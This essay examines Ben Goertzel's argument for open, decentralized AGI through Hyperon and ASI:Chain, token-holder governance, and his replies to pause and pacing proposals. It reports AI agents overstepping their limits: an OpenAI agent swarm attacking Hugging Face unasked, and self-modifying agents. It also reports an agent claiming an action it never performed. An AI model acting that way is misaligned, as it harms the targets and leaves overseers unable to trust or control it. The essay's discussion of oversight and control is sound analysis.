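# Ben Goertzel on open-source AGI and open weights

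## Goertzel's projects and what he means by open

Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher and entrepreneur who trained as a mathematician. Since the 1990s he has worked toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. He co-founded OpenCog, a project that develops AGI software in public, and leads SingularityNET, which builds infrastructure for running AI across many people's computers.

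Goertzel now thinks AGI will be safest on a network that outsiders can inspect and no single party owns. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he prefers such a network both to the closed laboratories of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI and to "an uncoordinated free-for-all of black-box open weights". He is known as an advocate of open source, and his objection to open weights depends on what exactly a developer opens.

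### Code, weights, data and control

Software is open source when its authors publish the code under terms that let anyone study, change and reuse it. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, is the standard example. The terms also let anyone fork the project, which means taking a copy and running or developing it independently, without needing the original authors' approval.

Programmers write a neural network's code, but a training process sets its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers tuned on large amounts of data. Most of what the network can do is encoded in these weights. A developer who releases open weights publishes the numbers so that others can run the model on their own hardware and alter it with further training. The developer often keeps the training data and training code private, so outsiders can use the model and experiment on it but cannot rebuild it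 from scratch or check what went into it.

Who controls a running system is a separate question from whether its code is open. A bank can run Linux, which is open source, on servers that only the bank controls. A decentralized network runs on many machines with many owners, and no single party controls it. Using many machines is not enough to make a system decentralized, since one company can own data centers on four continents.

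The table applies these distinctions to five cases. The Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3, and Anthropic makes Claude. Hyperon is the successor to OpenCog.

| System | Code | Weights or other learned content | Training data | Control of the running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Open | None | None | Whoever runs a copy |
| OpenCog | Open | No single trained network to publish | Each user's own | Whoever runs a copy |
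| Kimi K3 (open weights) | Enough to run the model | Open | Private | Whoever runs a copy |
| Claude (closed) | Private | Private | Private | Anthropic |
| Hyperon network (planned) | Open | Partly public, partly secret | Some public, some private to each machine's owner | Many owners, under voting rules still to come |

Linux, OpenCog and Kimi K3 have the same entry in the last column. People can run as many separate copies of each as they like, and each operator controls their own copy. Goertzel instead wants one large system with distributed ownership.

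Goertzel's plan also keeps one part secret, which departs from open source in the Linux sense. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes splitting the component that steers the network's reasoning into cryptographic pieces on many machines, so that nobody, including the operators, can read or copy the whole. He offers this as a defense against hostile forks, and it is still a proposal.

### From the web to OpenCog

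Goertzel had the idea of shared control before the open code. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast debate, he told Liron Shapira that as soon as the web appeared he was convinced AI would emerge there. He pictured a single AI modeled on the internet, with nodes on machines all over the world coordinating with "no central owner or controller".

In a network of strangers' machines, each owner can read, copy or tamper with whatever runs on theirs. Encryption is the natural remedy. Goertzel recalls that he first tried to combine worldwide distributed computing with strong encryption in 2001 and 2002, but gave up because the technology was not yet practical for AI. He and a friend also discussed using the combination for financial transactions, but decided that nobody would want a payment network so slow and expensive. He now mocks that judgment as a failure of imagination.

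OpenCog, which he co-founded in 2008 from older work and code, was open in a narrower way. Anyone could read, run and build on the source code. But each user ran a separate copy, and the license did not cover who would own an AGI if one of those copies became one.

That political question was already the main concern of Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who presented the paper *Open Source AI* at a workshop of the first AGI conference in March 2008. He sets out the concern in short notes over two decades in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his writings and comments. He holds that the social and political dangers of AI are more serious than the technical ones. He writes that human minds made mathematical models of things in the twentieth century to understand and control them, and that in the twenty-first century things will make such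 models of human minds for the same purpose. People who cannot see what these systems are for have little defense against whoever owns them. Hibbard therefore wants the public to "exercise collective, democratic control over this technology".

Hibbard asks developers to disclose more than source code. In February 2017, he responded to the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that a group of researchers drew up for the field, by saying they should include transparency about the purpose and means of advanced AI systems. A company could publish every line of a recommendation program without disclosing the behavior it hopes to produce in its users.

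Goertzel joined Hibbard in campaigning for transparent AI. On 11 March 2016 they and a few colleagues published *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* in the magazine of Humanity+, a transhumanist organization, along with a public petition. Some readers objected that open-source AI would teach malicious or careless people how to build dangerous systems. Hibbard published a reply on 16 March, and Goertzel also wrote one. Goertzel had already made a longer case for open development in a 2012 paper with Joel Pitt.

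### Why open code was no longer enough

Meanwhile, machine learning was changing how useful a code release was. Goertzel wrote on a web page dating from March 2016 or later that Google, Facebook and Microsoft had recently released open-source deep learning packages, including Google's TensorFlow. Students could now download software that Google's own engineers used, but they couldn't produce Google's models with it unless they also had Google's data and data centers. In January 2017 Hibbard noted down a blunt version of this point from Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu: "Data is the defensible barrier, not algorithms". Ng thought better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so.

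A company can publish most of the code for a large neural network and still keep most of its advantage. Linux doesn't have this problem, because an ordinary computer can build and run it from the published source.

A developer can also stop publishing. On his page about transparent AI, Goertzel recommended OpenAI as a well-funded new project, but warned that although it was starting out with open-source development, it was "not (currently) committed to open and transparent development for the long term".

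A decade later, Goertzel's account of the episode is harsher. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a post from about May 2026, he says he could tell exactly how open OpenAI was going to be from the vague statements about openness on its first website. The earlier page partly supports this. It shows that he noticed the missing commitment when OpenAI was new, but the word "currently" left room for a better outcome, and he still directed readers to the company.

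When OpenAI adopted a "capped profit" structure, Goertzel saw a commercial company attached to a nonprofit that had neither money nor power, and he expected investors' interests to take over once the software worked. He thinks no arrangement that depends on trusting the founders, including himself, survives enough pressure from capital. He still wants developers to build AGI in the open, "like Linux and the Internet", but he now adds that its governance must be irrevocable and its control distributed, so that a board vote or an acquisition cannot close it.

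One can accept this diagnosis of OpenAI without accepting the remedy. A foundation with binding rules might also keep a project open, without a blockchain or a worldwide network of machines, and the OpenAI case does not show which approach would work better.

### SingularityNET, the ASI Alliance and Hyperon

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 to try to open the parts of AI that a code license does not cover. The platform uses blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly, so that AI programs on different owners' machines can trade services without a company in the middle. That same year, it launched a token that programs can use to pay one another, and it set some tokens aside to pay developers who build for the platform. Goertzel told Shapira that an economy of AI agents sounded fanciful at the time and that few people took notice.

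In 2024 the token merged with those of other projects into one called ASI, for artificial superintelligence, and the organizations behind them formed the ASI Alliance. *ASI Alliance Chain Launch* (Noda, 2026) lists the other members as Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and CUDOS. By November 2025 the alliance described itself as Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS, without Ocean Protocol. Shapira put the token's total market value at $541 million on the day of the debate. Goertzel commented that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI".

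Hyperon, the intended AGI, stores many kinds of knowledge in one large graph, the Atomspace. Several kinds of AI work on this graph: neural networks, a probabilistic logic engine that draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises, and evolutionary learning, which proposes programs and tests them. Goertzel expects this design to be easier to inspect than a pure neural network, since a person can query the graph and read the chains of inference.

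His group intends to run Hyperon across many owners' machines on a blockchain called ASI:Chain. Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, is also meant for writing smart contracts on the chain, which are programs that the blockchain executes. Developers could then choose which steps of the AI's reasoning run on the blockchain and which run off it at ordinary speed.

For computing power, the plan depends on a technical bet. Neural networks are usually trained with backpropagation, which sends corrections back through all their layers, and the largest models are trained in giant data centers. Hyperon's developers favor predictive coding, in which each part of the network learns more from signals close to it. Goertzel argues that this kind of learning can run on large networks of ordinary computers or on modest server farms. If he is right, many owners can supply the hardware for an AGI. But if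 the method falls short at scale, the network will need giant data centers too, and their owners will have some control over it that licenses and voting rules can't remove.

### What Hyperon and ASI:Chain had delivered by 2026

The ASI Alliance says it announced the first joint release at the Web Summit in Lisbon on 13 November 2025. The release consisted of Hyperon Alpha 1 and the ASI:Chain DevNet, an early network where developers could create accounts, transfer test assets and try out applications. The main achievements in Hyperon were fast, scalable versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, and Goertzel said in the ASI Alliance's press release that there was "still work to be done".

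In March 2026 Noda wrote of the alliance "shipping production infrastructure", but the part of the chain that Noda lists as live is the DevNet. The project's roadmap, ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain*, marked all seven DevNet items as complete in April 2026. Work on the first public test network was in progress, including a web wallet, a faster version of the node software and the full consensus system by which the machines agree on the ledger. Every item for the main network was labelled "Not Started", including the first Hyperon shard (the section of the chain meant for Hyperon), outside audits and the "rollout of democratic governance mechanisms".

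Goertzel told Shapira that the group's own blockchain would launch around the end of 2026. The April roadmap schedules democratic governance for the second version of the main network, so it would come later.

Parts of Hyperon are already in use. The team's OmegaClaw agents combine a large language model with Hyperon's long-term memory and logic, and a product from the company Rejuve.Bio uses the logic engine to read biological data. Goertzel describes the infrastructure as "early but scalable" and says his colleagues still have to build the full cognitive architecture on top of it.

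Goertzel's plans for governing the network are only an outline. In DefiLlama's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, he mentions time locks, which delay a change so that others can react to it, and delegated proof of stake, in which token holders elect the operators who validate transactions. Votes normally count in proportion to holdings, as at a shareholders' meeting. Goertzel wants to weight votes by reputation as well and to set constitutional limits on what the collective may do. He concedes that preventing the richest members from capturing the network is an unsolved problem.

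He is also setting up an organization called OpenBGI (BGI stands for Beneficial General Intelligence). Its foundation is to hold the open-source code and permanently govern the mission, while a commercial arm, OpenBGI Labs, sells applications through joint ventures. At the time of that plan, anyone could read and fork the code, but organizations led by Goertzel and his partners still made the main decisions about Hyperon and its chain.

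## Why he holds that open development is safer and more legitimate

Goertzel's early case for openness was modest. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) say they believe "intuitively" that an open approach is probably better than a closed one, but that nobody can weigh the arguments rigorously and neither approach is a panacea. "Friendly" is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can guarantee Friendliness, so they look for ways to make it more likely.

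### Nine proposals and the problem of forks

Goertzel and Pitt write that some of their proposals assume an open approach, but they don't say which ones, so the right-hand column of this table is an interpretation.

| Proposal | What openness adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Build in the ability to learn ethics in several ways, including rules, empathy and habit | Nothing specific |
| 2. Teach the system ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development | More teachers |
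| 3. Give it stable goals arranged in a hierarchy | Nothing specific |
| 4. Keep early self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved | More people to consult, and more who can skip the consultation |
| 5. Link it tightly to the "Global Brain" of people, computers and the internet | Wide public contact, which a closed company can also have |
| 6. Foster deep discussion between people who disagree, to find shared values for the AGI | Depends on open participation more than on open code |
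| 7. Create a community of AGIs that support and correct one another | Depends on AGIs being able to inspect one another |
| 8. Advance AGI software and AGI ethics together | Lets outside theorists study a real system |
| 9. Develop AGI sooner rather than later | Nothing specific |

Proposals 6, 7 and 8 depend most on openness. In proposal 4, Goertzel and Pitt want an AGI to have a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs before it modifies itself, and they accept that this would slow it down. This fits badly with openness because anyone can fork an open project and delete that motivation.

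Goertzel told Shapira that his OmegaClaw agents used to modify themselves while running, and that his team later had each agent try out changes on a clone first. The code is public, so a user in a hurry can remove that step.

Goertzel and Pitt imagine one team using OpenCog to build an "AGI Nanny", which would hold back dangerous technology until people understood it better, while another team races toward rapid self-improvement with a fork of the same code. They don't explain how the careful team would win. A community of AGIs might restrain a member that goes wrong, but Goertzel and Pitt concede that this fails if one member suddenly becomes far more intelligent than the others. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, doubted for a similar reason that the paper's overall approach would work in a very fast takeoff.

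The ninth proposal comes closest to an answer. Goertzel and Pitt reasoned that the same ideas would take longer to develop on the computers of 2012 than on later ones. If developers started early, slow hardware would hold back reckless developers as well as careful ones. This argument has weakened because hardware is much better and Goertzel now sees the early stages of recursive self-improvement. He now hopes that a large network will improve faster than any fork that leaves it, so that careful developers can stay ahead without controlling everyone else.

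### Do many reviewers find the flaws?

Goertzel and Pitt take one argument for openness from ordinary software. They cite Linus's law, the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and argue that closed teams rarely get as much criticism as public projects. They add that outside theorists can't find specific flaws in a design they can't see.

The xz backdoor is a hard test of the maxim. Most Linux systems include xz, a set of compression tools that one volunteer had maintained for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and in February and March 2024 released two versions containing a hidden way into some Linux machines through their remote-login software. The attacker disguised the harmful code as test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public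 repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the bad versions had reached test editions of several Linux distributions, but not most servers.

Openness helped Freund trace the problem because he could read the source. But publishing code only allows outsiders to review it, and very few people had been checking xz. The attacker also gained access by volunteering, which open projects invite. Closed software is vulnerable too. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in SolarWinds's proprietary network-management software, and it went unnoticed for months.

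It is hard to tell how many people do that work for Hyperon. Cyberscope, a site that rates cryptocurrency projects, lists 176 contributors to SingularityNET's main GitHub account and 220 commits (recorded changes) over one year. These figures aren't specific to Hyperon, and they measure code contributions, not independent review. For comparison, around 2,000 developers contribute to each new version of the Linux kernel, released about every two months.

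Goertzel expects the network to attract scrutiny. He describes a kind of immune system in which thousands of people probe for weaknesses, the blockchain records where each component came from, and participants quickly share repairs. Having that many reviewers would be an advantage, but the project has to recruit them first. Records of origin would have done little to prevent the xz attack, because the harmful releases came from an authorized maintainer.

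### Can people read the system's reasoning?

Code review is also limited in AI because much of a system's behavior comes from what it has learned. Goertzel therefore strongly emphasizes observability, or how well outsiders can tell what an AI is doing and whether someone has changed or copied it. With a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, he thinks people mostly have to infer the system's goals from its behavior.

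Hyperon's chains of inference are meant to be readable. If the logic engine recommends a drug, for example, the chain might run from a test result to a probable infection to the drug, with numbers for how likely each statement is and how much evidence supports it. A doctor who knows that the test is unreliable can find and challenge the step that relies on it. Goertzel adds that people can read the programs that evolutionary learning produces and trace how the system directs its attention.

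A doctor can check a three-step chain of reasoning, but not one with three million steps. Software could check that each step of a long chain follows the rules of the logic, but it would be harder to check that the premises are true or that the overall plan is harmless.

A second difficulty comes from Goertzel and Pitt's own paper. They expected each copy of OpenCog to learn many new concepts from its own experience, and warned that these might have no "compact mapping into shared linguistic symbols". They planned a system, not yet built, to translate between copies, and a human inspector would presumably need a translator too. A fully explicit system would be easier to inspect, but they noted that most AGI researchers doubted such a system could reach advanced AGI with feasible computing power.

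The neural part of the system is harder to check. If the large language model in an OmegaClaw agent supplies a premise, a person can read the premise and every later step but may still not know why the model produced that premise.

Neural networks, meanwhile, have become less opaque. Researchers can identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognizable concepts, and can sometimes follow how one leads to another. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern for Texas that became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. As of late 2026, researchers still have no complete account of how any large model works.

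Hyperon thus has a larger advantage when its logic engine does the important reasoning than when a neural network does. Nobody has yet shown how much of a Hyperon-based AGI's thinking would be readable.

Outsiders also need access, which closed laboratories don't give them. Goertzel rates both closed laboratories and scattered open weights as low in observability. This is only partly right for open weights, because researchers can study the published model but can't see what people do with private copies.

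A commenter on Goertzel's post suggested monitoring an AI's results instead of its reasoning. The commenter runs a small system of AI agents, one of which fluently reported finishing an action it had never performed. A separate checker caught the error by comparing the report with what had actually happened. This method doesn't require readable reasoning, and closed companies can use it too.

### How well does secrecy protect?

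Goertzel and Pitt doubt that a closed group could keep a powerful AGI away from malicious people. Outsiders might take the AGI by force or subvert the group's leaders, and a member might defect for money or power, or because of a quarrel. They say history is full of such failures but give no examples.

A secret that eventually leaks can still limit who has a dangerous technology and give others time to prepare. For example, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. Publishing the design would have given it to every government, not only the Soviet one.

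Goertzel replies that AI secrets don't last long enough. He thinks espionage erodes a closed laboratory's lead, and that rivals gain similar abilities within months no matter who is ahead. He allows that secrecy might work in two extreme cases: if AGI needed huge facilities and nobody could find a way to shrink it, or if a worldwide surveillance state kept it secret.

His argument thus depends partly on his bet that AGI can run on ordinary hardware. Even if he is right, leaks would show only that closed development gives weak protection. To show that openness is safer, he also has to show that publishing helps defenders more than attackers. He now wants to keep secret the component that steers Hyperon's reasoning, which suggests he no longer treats secrecy as useless.

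### Who may decide for everyone?

Goertzel would object to a closed group even if it kept its secrets and meant well. He and Pitt are strongly skeptical of "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Their objection is about legitimacy, so it applies even if such a group builds a perfectly safe AGI.

Goertzel read the physicist Gerald Feinberg's 1968 book *The Prometheus Project* as a child in the early 1970s. He recalled to Shapira that Feinberg expected machines smarter than people within a few decades and asked what humanity should use such technology for. Feinberg wanted the United Nations to install computers around the world so that people could vote on the answer. Goertzel tells this story to explain his interest in AGI, not his distrust of elites, but Feinberg's proposal is a simple version of the principle that everyone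 should have a say.

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt preferred deliberation to a simple vote. They proposed "coherent blended volition", in which people with conflicting views explore possible futures together until they find values they can all live with. Each side must agree that the result keeps enough of what matters to it. They based this partly on a method of discussion that had helped South Africans find a peaceful way out of apartheid. Yudkowsky had proposed that a program work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt thought people should do this work themselves, because programming it would require too many subjective choices.

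By 2026 Goertzel's fears were more concrete. He told Shapira that the greatest danger lies between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will try to use AGI for their own ends. He asked whether AGI in the hands of many different groups is more frightening than Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each controlling one. He liked the idea of a benevolent, democratic world government but saw no prospect of one in the next few years.

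However, rejecting rule by three presidents doesn't make rule by token holders legitimate. Under delegated proof of stake, token holders elect operators called validators and stake their tokens, or lock them up, with them. A proposal passes if the holders of enough tokens vote and most of the tokens voted are in favor. Feinberg's scheme would give a farmer and a billionaire one vote each, but on a network that counts only tokens, the billionaire can buy millions of votes and a farmer without tokens has none.

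*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* examines the risk of capture in organizations run by blockchain votes. Anyone can buy voting tokens on the open market, so large holders can gather enough power to profit at small holders' expense. Goertzel concedes this risk but still thinks a network's goals would reflect a blend of its participants' goals, and so would come closer to the general welfare than a company's goal of profit or a state's goal of dominance.

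That depends on who the participants are. His plan to weight votes by reputation might help. *Reputation & Voting Weight System*, a SingularityNET design, would count non-monetary contributions in the network's grant votes. But whoever decides which contributions earn reputation also has power, and people who will live with AGI but never join the network would still have no vote.

### How the token votes have gone

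The 2024 token merger was a major test of this kind of governance. In April, holders of Fetch.ai's token, FET, voted on merging it with SingularityNET's token, AGIX. *ASI-02* (2024), the voting record, gives a turnout of 43.79%, just above the required 40%. Of the votes cast, 99.55% were in favor, with about 240.8 million FET for and 1.1 million against. At that turnout, owners of about 22% of the eligible tokens could have decided the result.

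These figures count tokens, not people. On Fetch.ai's type of blockchain, a validator also votes on behalf of any delegators who don't vote themselves, so a few operators can produce a large turnout. In *Beyond the Token Merger*, an apparently machine-written analysis from July 2026, Hayes reports 557 million staked FET, 91 active validators and about 25,000 delegators. Without a breakdown by stake size, these totals don't show how concentrated the voting power is.

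AGIX holders voted separately. CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reports that a "significant majority" approved the merger, but gives no turnout or vote count. *Miro Board comments from DF Focus Group Listening Session 11th April 2024* (2024) records anonymous remarks from a SingularityNET community session that month. Participants asked how many wallets had voted. Some called the process rushed or a done deal, and one called it "decentralisation theatre". Another supported the merger but thought the process resembled conventional finance. These participants may not represent all holders, but their complaints concern a real gap in the public record.

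In 2024, SingularityNET's elected Supervisory Council raised a broader objection, arguing in the organization's *Decentralization Blueprint* that neither open code nor a decentralized blockchain can replace widely including the people AGI will affect. The council also said the organization was spending more and more on development and "almost nothing" on ethics and safety. Its members had publicly disagreed with the SingularityNET Foundation over a major vote that they don't name. They concluded that sharing control of small budgets is fairly easy, but that community involvement is less welcome in strategy. They recommended something like a citizens' assembly, which would be closer to the deliberation Goertzel and Pitt had proposed.

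On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors from the alliance and resigned, effective immediately. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, the foundation wanted independent funding and control over its own token's economics. Holders had already converted about 81% of Ocean's tokens into FET, leaving roughly 270 million unconverted at 37,334 addresses. Fetch.ai's 2024 announcement, *$ASI Token Merger Approved!*, mentions merger votes by the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities, but none by Ocean's.

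According to Hayes, Ocean claimed that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert treasury tokens that belonged to an independent body. Ocean also said the alliance's governance was slow and put show ahead of products. Its former partners, Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, dispute this account.

Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, in turn accused Ocean of unauthorized token transfers. An analysis by the blockchain-data firm Bubblemaps, reported by Unchained, suggests that Ocean had converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million FET and moved most of them to an exchange or a broker. If that is right, one organization held more FET than all voters combined cast in the April 2024 vote. Ocean was free to leave, as members of a voluntary network should be, but its foundation made the decision, and The Block's account mentions no vote by token holders.

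Goertzel acknowledges that he has his "own horse in the AGI race". He told Shapira that customers might pay for an OpenBGI system in dollars, which the service would convert into ASI tokens behind the scenes, and that this would greatly increase the tokens' use. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AGI research, he said yes, because he thinks his group can reach AGI first. In 2012, a LessWrong commenter noted that he would benefit if people followed the ninth proposal. His interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a good reason to want outsiders to test whether Hyperon's reasoning is readable and its voting fair.

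## His reply to closed laboratories, pauses and national races

Goertzel wrote *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* in mid-2026 in reply to two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each had just explained how it thought the world should handle recursive self-improvement, and he found both answers shallow.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe three futures. Progress could stall. AI could do most of the work of AI development while people still choose the direction and judge the results. Or AI systems could design their own successors, and the rare misbehavior of today's models might then compound with each generation until people lose control. Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause work on the most capable models. Anthropic expects that it would do so if other leading developers verifiably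 did the same.

They acknowledge that a pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and that someone would have to decide what starts and ends it. They also admit that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of successful verification, but note that such arrangements took decades to build.

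In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI asks Congress to turn recent state safety laws into a national framework. The most capable models would have to go through tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the center missed its deadline. OpenAI also wants tighter export controls and more investment to protect the American lead in computing power, which it considers a safety measure as well as an economic one.

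Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had seen AI speed up its own development since the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes three steps:

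1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

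### The seven conditions

Goertzel criticizes Anthropic for treating speed as the master control and OpenAI for giving national leadership that role. He thinks the effect of either depends on seven deeper conditions, which he calls hinges.

| Condition | The question | His answer for Hyperon on ASI:Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need a giant, easily spotted data center? | No, it runs on scattered ordinary machines |
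| Observability | Can outsiders tell what the system is doing? | Yes, they can read its reasoning |
| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed up steadily or leap ahead? | Unknown, but people can watch each step |
| Forkability | Can someone take a copy and use its full power alone? | No, a copy loses much of its strength outside the network |
| Lead-scaling | Does a larger network keep pulling ahead of a breakaway copy? | Yes, because more participants improve it faster |
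| Offense-defense | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | It varies, and engineered diseases are the worst case |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent? | Yes, if the network can prevent capture by its richest members |

Goertzel's verdict therefore depends on what it takes to run an AGI. If it needs a giant data center, he accepts that governments can really choose whether to lock it down or let it spread. If anyone can take a full-strength copy and run it alone, openness gives the AGI to whoever wants to misuse it, so he rejects plain open weights.

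No single project controls all seven conditions, though Goertzel writes as if his design sets them. His team can make its own software readable, but it can't decide how much hardware a rival's AGI needs or how quickly that AGI improves itself.

Goertzel argues that in the world his architecture, Hyperon, would bring about, the chokepoint is gone, so Anthropic's pause "was never enforceable here in the first place". But the chokepoint would disappear only if Hyperon succeeds. Until then governments may still have one, and anyone who values the option to pause has a reason to worry about Hyperon itself.

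### Bans before and after an "AGI Sputnik"

The argument against bans goes back to 2012. Goertzel and Pitt considered the question separately for the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and officials that useful human-level AGI is near.

They argued that no government would want a ban before that moment. Search engines, trading programs and military planning software were already too valuable, and a country that held them back would encourage others to speed up. Lawmakers would also struggle to say where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. A dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop to devise tests for this and failed to agree on any.

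Goertzel and Pitt argued that after the Sputnik moment, some countries might ban AGI, but others would press on, and engineers would work faster than diplomats. Foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from far away, but they might not be able to detect a secret AGI project that way. Goertzel and Pitt feared that a widely broken ban would be worse than none, because it would move the work from cooperative countries to rogue ones. They allowed that there might be time for a treaty if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment.

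Some of Goertzel's reply has held up well. OpenAI says policymakers still lack reliable ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, which makes it hard to define what should trigger a pause. China dismissed the September proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Goertzel and Pitt wrongly thought it "remote and absurd" that a modern government would try to hold back AI already in practical use. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Many AI developers now want restraint too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an open letter of 28 July in which 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to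 support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

A government can evidently restrain a company within its reach, but Goertzel's newer argument is about developers it can't find. He says a verified pause makes sense only if the strongest AI comes from large training runs on computers that inspectors can identify. If AGI can grow on scattered ordinary machines, inspectors have no central site to check. He overstates how much Anthropic relies on easy inspection, since the company's article stresses how easily a developer could hide a training run.

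He has a better point about the comparison with nuclear weapons. Unlike missiles, AI can make a poor country richer, so the United States, already rich and heavily armed, would be asking poorer countries to give up economic growth as well as military power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also treats the history of arms control as an inadequate model.

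Amodei's evaluators would avoid part of the hardware problem because they would check a company from the inside, as some bank supervisors do, and wouldn't need to spot a data center from outside. They would need the company's consent or a law requiring access, and they couldn't check a developer who stays hidden or works for a government that keeps them out.

Goertzel replied to Amodei's first essay on 14 September with *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He grants that many of the concerns are reasonable but sees sincere worry "tangled up with crass self-interest" and elitism. He argues that evolution shaped people both to look after themselves and to serve their group, and that they tell themselves flattering stories about how well they balance the two. Goertzel says this applies to him as well, so it gives no reason to trust his plan over Amodei's,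 and a slowdown that suits Anthropic might still reduce the risk.

### Whether AGI will need giant data centers

For now, large data centers produce the most capable models. In 2024, training over the internet lagged far behind. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The same year, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens, using machines spread over three continents.

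A common rule of thumb estimates the work of training as six calculations per parameter per token:

- Llama 3.1: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations
- INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² calculations

The run over the internet was about 630 times smaller. Developers have scaled up both kinds of training since then, but INTELLECT-1 also relied on contributors with servers full of H100s, not home computers. Authorities who couldn't find one giant building might still have traced the sale of the chips.

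Goertzel expects predictive coding and Hyperon's non-neural parts to avoid both limits. He has not yet shown this with a system that matches frontier models, and he describes what will happen "if" his team gets past the level of large language models.

Running a finished model takes much less computing than training it, but a model with open weights may still be too large for ordinary hardware. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte), needs 1.4 terabytes of memory for its weights alone. That equals the memory of about 88 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

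If 88 owners ran the model as a chain over the internet, every token would have to pass through all their machines. At 20 milliseconds per hop, each token would take about 1.7 seconds in transit, and a 500-token answer would take almost 15 minutes. A single server with eight of the largest data-center chips could hold the whole model and answer quickly, but it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few individuals can afford one, but thousands of companies can, and that is already too many for inspectors to watch closely.

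So the chokepoint is fairly strong for training a frontier model and weak for running one whose weights are public. A pause on new training could still work for a while. Hyperon would make training and running harder to separate, because Goertzel wants an AGI that keeps learning as it works. He told Shapira that he doesn't expect to reach AGI by training a model, freezing its weights and then using it. Each owner's machine would need enough power to help with the learning as well as run the system.

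Distillation also weakens the chokepoint. In a statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei says distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of American ones. This supports Goertzel's view that abilities spread quickly. But these abilities have spread to other well-funded laboratories, and someone still has to train the stronger model that the others imitate.

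### How much a few months matter

Goertzel thinks the value of being first depends on the speed of takeoff. The leader would gain a commercial advantage and some prestige if AI improves itself steadily, but might control the future if it leaps ahead. He says nobody knows which will happen, and argues that his network is safer at any speed because people can follow its improvements.

He told Shapira that he expects human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities within six to twelve months after that. He thinks an AGI could rewrite its own software to use its existing hardware 10 or 100 times more efficiently, and better chips would follow a year or two later. He doesn't expect all this in a week, mainly because a sensible AGI might be careful about altering its own mind.

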